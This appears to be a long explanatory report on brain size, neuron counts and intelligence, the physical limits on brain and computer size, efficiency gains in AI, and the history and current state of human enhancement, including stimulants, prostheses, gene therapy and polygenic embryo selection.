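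It is also unclear whether people with larger brains tend to be more intelligent because they have more neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that counted cortical neurons after death, with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. In each, some people had about twice as many as others. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2015 that mice with larger brains did not have more neurons. Pietschnig and colleagues think the correlation between brain size and intelligence in people is too weak for neuron numbers alone to explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

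### Why a brain twice the size would not simply add points

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is *z* standard deviations larger than average should score above average by

0.24 × 15 × *z* = 3.6*z* points.

A brain one standard deviation larger therefore predicts 3.6 more IQ points, but brain size is a weak predictor of any one person's IQ. Among people with brains of exactly the same size, IQ would still have a standard deviation of about 14.6, compared with 15 in the general population. If two people's brains differ by one standard deviation, the one with the larger brain has only about a 57% chance of scoring higher.

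The figures from Nave and colleagues imply that one standard deviation in brain volume is roughly 146 cubic centimetres. A typical brain has a volume of about 1,400, so doubling it would add nearly ten standard deviations. If the line continued that far, the gain would be about 35 IQ points. That is surprisingly modest, since about one person in a hundred already has an IQ of 135 or more, nearly always with a brain much smaller than 2,800 cubic centimetres.

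The same line also gives absurd results for smaller brains. A chimpanzee's brain volume is nearly seven human standard deviations below the human average, so the line predicts an IQ of about 76. People with that score can talk and often hold jobs. The line fails because it describes small differences among brains with the same basic design, and chimpanzee and human brains differ in much more than volume.

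There is no better reason to trust it for a doubled brain. Nobody in these studies had a brain near that size, and Nave and colleagues observe that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, at the extremes of their sample. Enlarging a brain would also lengthen the paths its signals must travel. Depending on how its builders handled the longer paths, the doubled brain might gain far more than 35 points or work worse than an ordinary one.

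### People with missing brain tissue, and people with tiny brains

In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant in *The Lancet*. He was married with two children and had gone to hospital because of a weak leg. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull and that his brain had become a thin layer around it. His IQ was 75, well below average but evidently enough for his job and family life. Around 1980 the British paediatrician John Lorber reported on a mathematics student with a similar condition and an IQ of 126, though other doctors doubted his reading of the scans.

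These cases are weaker evidence against neuron counts than they appear. Fluid that builds up slowly can squeeze tissue against the skull without killing most of the cells, and nobody counted either man's neurons. The cases do show that a brain can look very abnormal and still support an ordinary life, especially if it has been adapting since childhood.

The case of a Chinese woman born without a cerebellum is a more direct test. Her doctors described it in the journal *Brain* when she was in her twenties. She had walked and talked late, and her movements remained unsteady, but her mental impairment was only mild. The cerebellum normally holds about 80% of a person's neurons, so if the rest of her brain was typical, she had roughly a fifth of the usual total. This is good evidence that the total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. The cerebellum may still normally contribute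 to thought, because her brain may have found other ways to do its work. Magielse and colleagues cite evidence that the cerebellum takes part in working memory and decision-making.

*Homo floresiensis* is harder to explain by its number of cortical neurons. This human species was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago. Its brain was a little over 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of an orangutan's, and the rule for primates would give it fewer than 8 billion cortical neurons. Excavators found stone tools in the same cave as its bones and think it made them. Wild orangutans don't make stone tools, so if the excavators are right, something other than the number of neurons probably made the difference. However, the neuron count is only an estimate, and making simple flakes requires much less intelligence than building a telescope.

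### Wiring, childhood and culture

Connections may matter more than the number of cells. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* reports that the surface area of certain parts of the cortex, and how efficiently brain regions connect with one another, account for part of the link between people's genes and their test scores. Luppi and colleagues emphasize the human association cortex, which combines information from several senses and is larger than expected even for a primate with a brain as big as ours. Two brains with equal numbers of cortical neurons could therefore differ greatly in how many are available for reasoning.

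Packing neurons more closely is another alternative to enlarging the brain. It shortens the distances between them, and parrots and crows, whose neurons are densely packed, show how much a very small brain can do. But dense packing also fits more neurons into the same space, so it does not obviously make neuron counts less important.

Luppi and colleagues also point to the long human childhood. People depend on adults for many years, which is dangerous and takes a lot of resources, but it gives them time to explore and to learn what earlier generations discovered. One of those discoveries was cooking, which extracts more energy from food and may have helped feed a larger brain. So culture may have helped increase the number of neurons as well as making better use of them.

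Culture can also increase people's abilities while their brains hardly change. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing, algebra or microscopes. During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect. The gain in each decade was nearly as large as the difference in scores associated with one standard deviation of brain size. Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with tests, but schooling and better health are more plausible causes than a rapid increase in cortical neurons.

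People's abilities vary widely for reasons that have little to do with brain size, so neuron count isn't *the* bottleneck on human intelligence, if that means little else could improve a mind until it had more neurons. It is still plausible that, among animals with similar kinds of brain, those with more cortical neurons can usually do more, and no amount of schooling will teach a macaque calculus. Neuron count may therefore set a ceiling that most human minds are well below. If so, people could become a good deal more intelligent through better health, education or neural wiring before needing more neurons.

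## How large and fast could a brain become, compared with a computer?

If the number of neurons limits human intelligence, a larger brain might raise that limit. But a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis, and a larger brain would need more food and cooling. Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that the wiring between neurons would stop a brain from improving long before any of these obstacles did.

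### Birth, energy and heat

The pelvis limits the size of a newborn's brain more than an adult's. Primates with larger brains tend to have one baby at a time and to mature slowly, and much of the brain's growth can happen after birth. Hofman therefore thinks the adult human brain could grow further without radically changing how it develops in the womb. This would mean a longer childhood and fewer children. Doctors can also bypass the pelvis with a caesarean section.

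The brain gives off about 15 watts of heat, and blood carries most of it away. A larger brain would need cooler blood or a faster flow. But blood vessels take up only about 4% of the brain, and Hofman sees no reason why the heart and arteries could not evolve to deliver more blood. He cites a 1995 analysis by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, who concluded that heat and energy alone would probably not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

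Such a brain would still need a lot of energy. If energy use per cubic centimetre stayed the same, a brain ten times as large would use 150 watts, more than an adult's whole body uses at rest. Its owner would have to eat about 2,800 extra kilocalories a day, roughly as much as a second person eats. An ancestor who had to find every meal might have starved, but someone with a supermarket nearby could easily get enough food.

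### Why the wiring takes over

The grey matter of the cortex contains the neurons' cell bodies and their short connections. The white matter beneath it consists of axons, the long fibres that link distant regions, many of them insulated by a fatty substance called myelin. Hofman treats small columns of neurons in the grey matter as the cortex's processing units and asks how much white matter it takes to connect them.

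If every unit had its own fibre to every other unit, *U* units would need *U* × (*U* − 1) fibres. Ten units would need 90 fibres and twenty would need 380, so doubling the units would roughly quadruple the wiring. No large brain could be wired this way. Hofman estimates that each unit in the human brain connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal can get from any unit to any other in about two steps.

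Even sparse wiring becomes a problem as a brain grows, because longer fibres must also be thicker to deliver signals as quickly. Signal speed in an insulated fibre is proportional to the fibre's diameter, a standard result used in the neuron model in *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* (Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage, 2022). If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, distances inside it grow by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of 2. To deliver a signal in the same time, a fibre must be 1.26 times as long and 1.26 times as thick, so it takes up twice as much space (1.26³ ≈ 2). If the larger brain also has twice as many fibres, it needs four times as much white matter in only twice the volume.

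Across monkeys, apes and people, doubling the volume of the brain roughly doubles the grey matter and multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. Because the white matter increases less than fourfold, larger brains must have relatively fewer long connections, slower ones, or both. White matter still grows faster than the brain as a whole, so its share rises from about 22% in a monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres to about 35% in a human brain. If the trend continued, it would reach about half in a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

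Hofman then calculates how much room the cortex and its wiring would leave for the rest of the brain, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. In his model, these other parts grow with the brain until it reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres, when they take up 366 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size they shrink, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would have no room. Hofman concludes that a brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours, and becomes less efficient if it grows further.

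### How firm is the limit?

All of this extrapolates from existing primates, none of which has a brain anywhere near 3,500 cubic centimetres. The trend already fits humans imperfectly. Hofman's figures for smaller and larger brains imply that white matter should make up about 41% of a brain the size of ours, well above the 35% he reports for humans. A larger human brain might depart further from the trend.

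The weakest step in Hofman's argument is the last, which infers the power of the whole brain from the volume of the parts outside the cortex. He reasons that a brain with an enormous cortex and little else would integrate information poorly. He may be right, but the woman born without a cerebellum had only mild mental impairment, so the volume of these parts is at best a rough guide to what a brain can do.

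Hofman cites two older estimates that are somewhat smaller. Prothero and Sundsten calculated in 1984 that the openings through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex would reach their greatest total area in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues looked at signal speed and the number of connections, and found the best size to be about twice today's. In their model, the human brain's processing is already within 20–30% of the optimum, so doubling the brain's volume would improve it by only about 25–43%.

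The three methods give similar answers, which is mildly reassuring, but they all assume that the basic design stays the same. Elephant brains already exceed the estimated limit of 3,500 cubic centimetres, so it does not apply to mammals in general. However, an elephant's brain has so few of its neurons in the cortex that it is no guide to a giant primate brain. A different design might also pack neurons as densely as the brains of parrots and crows do. Evolution may offset part of the conduction delay, the time a signal takes to travel from one part to another. Desai-Chowdhry and colleagues predict that this delay grows with only the fourth root of body size, so an animal 16 times as heavy would have delays only twice as long. Their model describes single neurons, though, and does not give a maximum brain size.

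### Adding to a living brain

In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2008) described two experiments that he thought scientists could already attempt in people. One was to alter the genes that control brain growth in an embryo. In the 1990s, biologists made a gene called X-Otx2 more active in frog embryos, which then developed a larger midbrain and forebrain. This shows that changing a single gene's activity can enlarge much of the brain, but not that the frogs would have been more intelligent.

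Later work used a species closer to humans. In 2020 Heide, Huttner and colleagues put ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, into marmoset fetuses. The fetuses' cortex grew larger and began to fold, although a marmoset's cortex is normally almost smooth. The team ended the pregnancies before birth, so we don't know how the animals would have behaved. Mice given the same gene had a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on a test of flexible memory.

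Walker's other experiment was to add fetal neurons to the cortex of a healthy adult. Thomas Freeman and colleagues had grafted fetal tissue into the brains of seven people with Huntington's disease, a fatal illness that destroys neurons, and reported signs of at least short-term benefit. One patient died of an unrelated cause 18 months later, and the autopsy showed that the body had not rejected the tissue, which had become part of the surrounding brain. In 2022 researchers at Stanford transplanted laboratory-grown human cortical tissue into newborn rats, and some of its neurons responded when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers.

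Transplanted neurons can survive and form connections in both rats and people. But replacing cells that a disease has destroyed is easier to justify, and probably easier to do, than improving a brain that already works. An adult's skull also doesn't grow to make room. Walker accepted that his volunteers might end up no more intelligent, or even less intelligent. He thought it best to begin with adults because an embryo cannot consent.

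A third idea addresses the wiring problem directly. The online essay *Prosthetic connectivity* suggests implanting electrodes that detect when neurons fire in one region and connecting them to electrodes that stimulate neurons in another. Metal wires might carry more signals in the same space than thick axons can. However, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain already contains over 200 million axons, so a noticeable improvement might take millions of new connections. Each electrode could also kill some of the neurons around it, and electrodes might be unable to quieten neurons as many natural connections do. The essay calls the idea "pure speculation". In 2013 Guggenmos, Nudo and colleagues built one small link of this kind in rats with brain injuries. The rats became much better at reaching for food, but this restored a lost ability rather than adding a new one.

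### How far apart can the parts of a mind be?

Computers also need time to send signals from one part to another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the two cases, in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two points in a mind and back again within 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way, so for signals of speed *v* the greatest possible diameter is

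*d* = *v* × 0.005 seconds,

and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of π*d*³/6.

| Signal speed | Greatest diameter | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres a second | 6 cm | 0.11 litres, about the size of a monkey's brain |
| 28 metres a second | 14 cm | 1.4 litres, about the size of a human brain |
| 120 metres a second (the fastest nerve fibres) | 60 cm | 113 litres, or 0.11 cubic metres |
| 210 million metres a second (70% of the speed of light) | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres |
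| 300 million metres a second (the speed of light) | 1,500 km | 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres |

Bostrom uses a signal speed of 120 metres a second for the brain and arrives at a volume of 0.11 cubic metres (113 litres), about 80 times the size of a human brain and 32 times Hofman's limit. The gap is so wide because Bostrom considers only distance, while Hofman tries to estimate the size at which a brain runs out of space. Bostrom's calculation gives every signal the speed of the thickest fibres without allowing for the space those fibres take up, and it ignores the time neurons take to pass a signal on. If signals travelled a tenth as fast, the volume would be a thousand times smaller. His figure is therefore an upper bound that no real brain could approach.

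For electronics, Bostrom gives a volume about that of a dwarf planet. AI Impacts' copy lost the exponent's formatting and prints the figure as "6.1×10173", but it must be 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, since he describes it as eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the brain. He mentions the full speed of light, but that volume implies signals travelling at only about 70% of it, roughly the speed of light in glass. Sandberg (2012) notes in *Fermi Paradox and Transcension* that optical fibres are therefore no faster than electrical signals. The lower speed gives the sphere about a third of the volume it would have at full light speed, which hardly affects the comparison with brains.

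A more serious problem is that a 10-millisecond delay is much longer relative to a computer's speed than to a brain's. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so it could fire twice while waiting for a reply, whereas a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second would go through 20 million cycles. As Sandberg puts it, the faster a system processes information, the longer its delays appear from the inside. If an electronic mind could wait only two cycles for a reply, it could be only about 10 centimetres across, smaller than a human brain. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) calculates that a signal would need 0.04 seconds to cross an Earth-sized computer, so the whole machine could act in step only about 25 times a second.

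A computer can therefore be very large or very tightly connected for its speed, but not both, so engineers keep most work local and send messages between distant parts less often. Large brains seem to do the same, since Hofman reports that they tend to have more specialised areas. A data centre can also run thousands of copies of one model that hardly need to communicate.

### Bostrom's other hardware advantages in 2026

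Bostrom also expected digital minds to benefit from faster and more numerous computing elements, larger memories and greater reliability. He was right about raw speed, since 2 billion cycles a second is ten million times a neuron's 200. But each cycle does very little. A large language model needs billions of operations to produce one word, and although it writes much faster than a person, it is nowhere near ten million times faster.

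Chips have improved in recent years mainly by doing more things at once, a trend Sotala (2012) noted in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. This helps less with steps that must be done in order, which limit a computer much as waiting for experiments limits a fast thinker. If 5% of a task must be done in sequence, even a million processors make it less than 20 times as fast. Sotala adds that extra processors can still help by letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once or take more into account in a decision.

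Machines have pulled furthest ahead of brains in their number of elements. Human ancestors needed about 2.5 million years to triple the size of their brains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold every year. Money and electricity limit this growth, rather than the size of a skull. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

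Memory is harder to compare, because nobody knows how much a brain holds. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult stores about a billion bits, while Hofman gives a capacity of 1.25 × 10^12 bytes, ten thousand times as much. Even the larger amount fits on an inexpensive disk. People can keep only four or five items in mind at once, whereas current models can take in a whole book. But these capacities don't measure how well a person or a model reasons about all that they hold.

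Reliability has turned out to be the most misleading item on the list. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, and programs don't get tired. If a chip fails, another can run the same program, so a mind can survive the loss of its hardware. But reliable hardware doesn't guarantee reliable thinking. The best models gave inconsistent answers in *Humanity's First Exam* for reasons unrelated to faulty transistors.

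Bostrom also listed software advantages. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly and exchange what they have learned, and their makers can edit them. For example, researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain's cortex, see what happened and undo the change, which Walker's surgeons could not do.

### Getting more from the same computer

Just as a raven does more with each gram of brain than a whale does, a well-designed AI model can do more with each chip. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less computing power to train it.

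The price of AI shows how quickly such improvements add up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched it for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

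Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their prices to compete, rather than from better software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Software improvements then accounted for a factor of about 3 a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined that work with three other estimates and got about 2.5, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5 a year, the same chips would do nearly a hundred times as much of the same work after five years.

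Buyers may not notice a saving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models write out so much more reasoning that it cancels out the lower price per word. Roodman and Bye instead look for the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, which customers don't always choose.

Good design doesn't make size irrelevant either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gain from better software came from switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit depended heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put ten years of software progress at 22,000-fold, but in very small training runs it might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. The best designs help mainly in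 large systems, so a small computer with excellent software can't replace a large one.

Efficiency also differs from ability. If a model does the same work with half the computing, its owners can run twice as many copies, but Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than one outstanding scientist. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up by itself only if AI systems become more efficient and take over research tasks that only people could do before, both fast enough. Efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Each doubling of total past research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7, and anything below 2 would let progress slow down.

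Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The model includes only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the chips needed to train new models and test ideas, so progress on fixed hardware might slow sooner than the simulations suggest.

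## In human enhancement, does the mind or the body come first?

The earliest recorded hopes for enhancement concern the body. In the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, which is nearly 4,000 years old, a king searches the seabed for a herb to keep him from dying. Alchemists later tried to make an elixir of life. In the 1920s two British scientists asked in some detail how people might also improve their minds, and in what order the changes would come. Their short books gave different answers, and both influenced transhumanism, the movement that advocates using technology to go beyond our present biological limits.

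### Haldane's breeders and Bernal's surgeons

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane started with heredity, forecasting that selective breeding would improve talent and character early on. He presented much of his forecast as an essay by a rather stupid undergraduate of the 2070s. In this imaginary history, scientists grow the first baby outside a womb in 1951, and eventually fewer than 30% of British children are born from a womb. A small, carefully chosen group of men and women supplies the eggs and sperm, so each generation surpasses the last. The student's examples are more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft.

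Haldane only afterwards turned to improving living people directly. He thought drugs or treatments for the glands might one day stimulate the imagination or control the passions, but that biologists knew too little to say how.

His scheme requires somebody to decide who may become a parent. Cruder versions of the idea were already law in parts of the United States, which forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and Nazi Germany's eugenics programme ended in mass murder. Later transhumanists have mostly wanted individuals, not the state, to make such choices.

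The physicist J. D. Bernal thought that breeding would improve humans slowly, and that the limits of flesh and blood would eventually stop it. In *The Flesh*, a chapter of a book he published in 1929, he proposed surgery instead. A person would spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply, and connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones and mechanical limbs. Bernal thought such a brain might live for 300 or even 1,000 years. Later, surgeons would link brains together, and the people would gradually come to think as one.

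In this sequence the body changes first, but for the sake of the mind. Bernal complained that a modern worker's limbs used nine-tenths of the energy from food and did little for the thinking that people increasingly lived by.

Bernal also thought that the mind had to come first in another way. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he argued that people could remake their bodies only if they kept the ability to think creatively and the desire to use it. By the "devil" he meant the psychological obstacles to this, such as fear of mechanisation or a contentment that leaves nobody wanting change. Yet he expected people to alter their bodies before they understood how this would affect their minds. He thought the changes might wreck the whole organism or unexpectedly make it much more intelligent.

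### The case for each order

The main argument for enhancing the mind first is that better thinkers would invent other enhancements sooner. The statistician I. J. Good gave an extreme version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that the first machine far more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people ever needed to make, because it could design everything after that. The same reasoning applies to an enhanced biologist, though the effect would be smaller.

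Even a modest rise in average IQ could greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, about 14 people in 10,000 score above 145. Raising the average by 7 points without changing the spread would increase that number to about 57. If exceptional people make a large share of discoveries, having four times as many of them could matter more than one would expect from a 7-point gain.

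The argument depends on two further premises: that a lack of ideas is the main obstacle to other enhancements, and that somebody knows how to make healthy people think better. Ideas are often scarce, but a drug against ageing also needs long trials, which cleverer scientists could shorten only somewhat. Experiments are needed to find out whether anybody can make healthy people think much better.

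The case for starting with the body is more practical. A researcher can weigh a person, time a run or count red blood cells, and other researchers will accept the number. Mental abilities are harder to measure. When the same people take UK Biobank's short reasoning test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61. Bodies are also easier to repair. Surgeons cannot replace a failing memory, but they routinely replace worn hips, and more than half of the artificial hips last 25 years.

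(Ageing is an exception to the point about measurement. Anybody can tell whether a person is alive, but a trial that measures lifespan directly might outlast the people running it.)

Longer healthy lives would also give minds more time. A scientist who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 productive years. Ten more healthy years would add a quarter to that without further schooling, a larger gain than most drugs for concentration could produce. But longer lives can cause trouble for the next generation, and laboratories could have the same problem that Haldane observed in English estates. Estates used to pass from a father who died at about 40 to a son of about 20. By the 1920s, he wrote, the father "dodders on till about eighty", and the son inherits at 50, too late to learn the work.

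Someone could accept both cases and expect bodies to improve earlier but better minds to matter more eventually, because the case for minds is about causes and the case for bodies is mostly about timing.

### Why hasn't evolution already done it?

Anyone who offers to improve a healthy body or brain faces an awkward question, which Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned into a test. If the change would be an improvement, why didn't people evolve that way? They recognise three kinds of good answer:

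- Conditions have changed, so a compromise that suited hunter-gatherers no longer suits us.
- Natural selection could not produce the trait, or has not had time to spread it.
- People want something that natural selection doesn't favour, such as reliable contraception.

If nobody can give one of these kinds of answer, the proposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated the test in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021) and gave an example of how slowly selection can work. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. That is over 200,000 years, so some useful genetic variants may still be rare simply because they are new.

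Drugs that help people concentrate are a good example of mental enhancement. Being easily distracted may have helped our ancestors notice predators, but it just wastes an office worker's time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that a drug such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) could help, although the user might lose some relaxed, wandering thought and some awareness of the surroundings. They are more doubtful about modafinil, which keeps people awake, because sleep does more than save energy. Plentiful food makes saving energy less important, but it doesn't replace sleep's other functions, which scientists don't understand well.

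Appetite is the physical example. When food was often scarce, it made sense to crave rich food and store the surplus as fat. Where food is reliable, the same cravings make many people ill, so a drug that reduced appetite would pass the test. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the test could not explain why diets and pills had achieved so little, but they thought it allowed for an effective treatment that needed no great advance in technology.

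Drugs that imitate gut hormones now reduce appetite and produce large, reliable weight loss, while drugs for concentration have only small effects on healthy people. Both kinds of drug pass the evolutionary test for the same reason, so passing it is a reason to try a treatment but doesn't predict how well it will work.

### What can people do to their bodies in 2026?

In a randomised trial published by Jastreboff and colleagues in 2022, 2,539 adults with obesity or related health problems took the weight-loss drug tirzepatide or a placebo for 72 weeks. Those on the highest dose lost 20.9% of their weight on average, compared with 3.1% on the placebo. In another randomised trial, people who stopped taking tirzepatide after 36 weeks regained about half of the lost weight within a year. These patients started well above a healthy weight, so the drug mostly moved them back towards the normal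 range.

Testosterone can enhance the bodies of healthy people. Bhasin and colleagues (1996) gave healthy men either a placebo or 600 milligrams of testosterone a week, several times what the body makes, for ten weeks. Men who took the placebo and lifted weights gained about 2 kilograms of lean tissue. Men who took testosterone without training gained 3.2 kilograms, and men who did both gained 6.1. High doses also suppress sperm production and can harm the heart, which may be one reason men don't naturally make that much.

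Some drugs that athletes use have less clear effects. Erythropoietin, or EPO, raises the number of red blood cells, and many professional cyclists have taken it. When Heuberger and colleagues (2017) tested it on 48 well-trained cyclists, it improved their results in a laboratory test of maximum effort but made no difference to their times in a race up Mont Ventoux.

Prostheses mainly restore lost function. Song, Herr and colleagues (2024) studied seven people with below-knee amputations whose surgeons had reconnected pairs of muscles in the stump to help them feel and control a robotic leg. They could walk 41% faster than a comparison group with ordinary amputations, and about as fast as people with two natural legs. The long jumper Markus Rehm, who has one carbon-fibre blade, comes closer to exceeding normal human ability. He jumped 8.72 metres in 2023, farther than the winners of the 2021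 and 2024 Olympic finals. Researchers who studied him found that the blade slowed his run-up but helped his take-off, so its overall effect is unclear.

A Stanford team led by Patrick Slade built a motorised boot for people with healthy legs. It adjusts to the wearer's stride, and in 2022 the team reported that people who wore it outdoors walked 9% faster and used 17% less energy over the same distance. The boot takes wearers beyond their normal ability, but only while they have it on.

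Gene therapy has produced some of the most impressive results, all of them in sick people. Doctors can now edit a patient's own blood-forming cells to treat sickle-cell disease, which deforms red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. In a 2024 report by Frangoul and colleagues, 29 of 30 patients went at least a year without a severe attack. But the patients first needed chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells. It is reasonable to go through that to escape a deadly disease, but much harder to justify it for running a little faster.

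Trials against ageing have achieved the least. The drug rapamycin extended the lives of male mice by 9% and female mice by 14%, even when treatment began in middle age. In the PEARL trial, healthy people took small weekly doses for 48 weeks. The trial's main measure, the fat around the organs, did not change significantly, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. No trial has shown that a drug makes healthy people live longer. The body-first argument therefore rests partly on hope, because medicine is furthest from achieving the most valuable benefit it predicts, decades of extra time for thinking.

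### What can people do to their minds?

Stimulants improve healthy people's cognitive performance a little. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined placebo-controlled studies and found that methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects of about 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil's overall effect was 0.12, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. On the IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but these studies measured separate tasks over a few hours, so they don't show a lasting gain in intelligence.

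People can also pay attention for longer without thinking better. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, modafinil, amphetamine or a placebo on different days and had them solve puzzles about packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, they worked longer and tried more moves but chose them less well. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

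Brain stimulation has mixed results. Horvath and colleagues (2015) reviewed experiments that passed a weak, steady current through the scalps of healthy people for a single session, and found no reliable effect on thinking. Grover and colleagues (2022) used rhythmic currents on people aged 65 to 88, for 20 minutes a day over four days. The volunteers' memory for lists of words improved for at least a month. Memory usually declines at that age, so the stimulation may have restored some of what they had lost.

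Brain-computer interfaces have so far helped people who cannot move or speak. Card and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. A computer turned the signals from his attempts to talk into words, with 97.5% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute, which let him talk with his family and friends again. Ordinary conversation is about 160 words a minute, so the device would not help a healthy person communicate faster.

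A faster connection might not make anyone a deeper thinker. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has surveyed ways to make people much more intelligent, points out that programmers don't know what a computer should do with signals from neurons to help with creative or philosophical problems. Current implants also provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect would probably need more than a million.

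In living adults, bodily enhancement is ahead of mental enhancement. Testosterone makes healthy men much stronger within weeks, and nothing comparable exists for reasoning. The comparison is less clear if tools count. Bernal counted clothes and spectacles as additions to the body, and by that standard a search engine or an AI assistant is an addition to the mind. These tools let many people do work they could not do alone, but they do not change people's unaided memory and reasoning.

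### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only biological method on sale that might raise the intelligence of healthy people by several IQ points. During in vitro fertilisation, the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo. A company then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences that correlate with test results. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. This changes which embryo becomes a child but doesn't improve any of the embryos.

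The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and on how widely their predicted IQs vary:

gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos with the same parents, and *E*(*n*) is how far above average the best of *n* random draws is expected to be, in standard deviations. For a bell curve, *E* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Going from ten embryos to twenty therefore increases the gain by only about a fifth.

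The spread *σ* depends on how good the predictor is. Brothers and sisters differ by only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people do, so a score whose direct genetic effects have a correlation of *r* with IQ gives

*σ* = 15 × *r* / √2.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that embryo selection alone might have a significant but probably not drastic impact over 50 years. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives an average gain of 11.5 points when selecting from ten embryos. That gain would require a nearly ideal predictor, which nobody had. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016 and 2017, lowered the upper bound to 9 points because the common genetic differences that companies measure explain only part of the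 inherited variation.

Companies including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus now offer to rank embryos by polygenic scores (Live Science, 2026). *Want a tall, smart child?* describes New York posters for Nucleus Genomics, which offers to screen embryos for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* lets couples use the company's IQ predictor through a routine test that clinics worldwide already perform. Among 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank, Herasight's score had a direct effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.355 with a short reasoning test. After correcting for errors in the tests and adding a sample of American children, the company estimated a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability.

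The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more pessimistic. It uses 4.9% as the share of IQ differences that the best published scores could explain, and 14% as the maximum for any score of this type within families. Putting all these figures into the formula gives the following gains.

| Predictor | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
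|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Published scores (4.9%) | 2.3 points | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| The essay's ceiling (14%) | 4.0 points | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Herasight, as measured | 3.8 points | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Herasight, corrected for test error | 4.8 points | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

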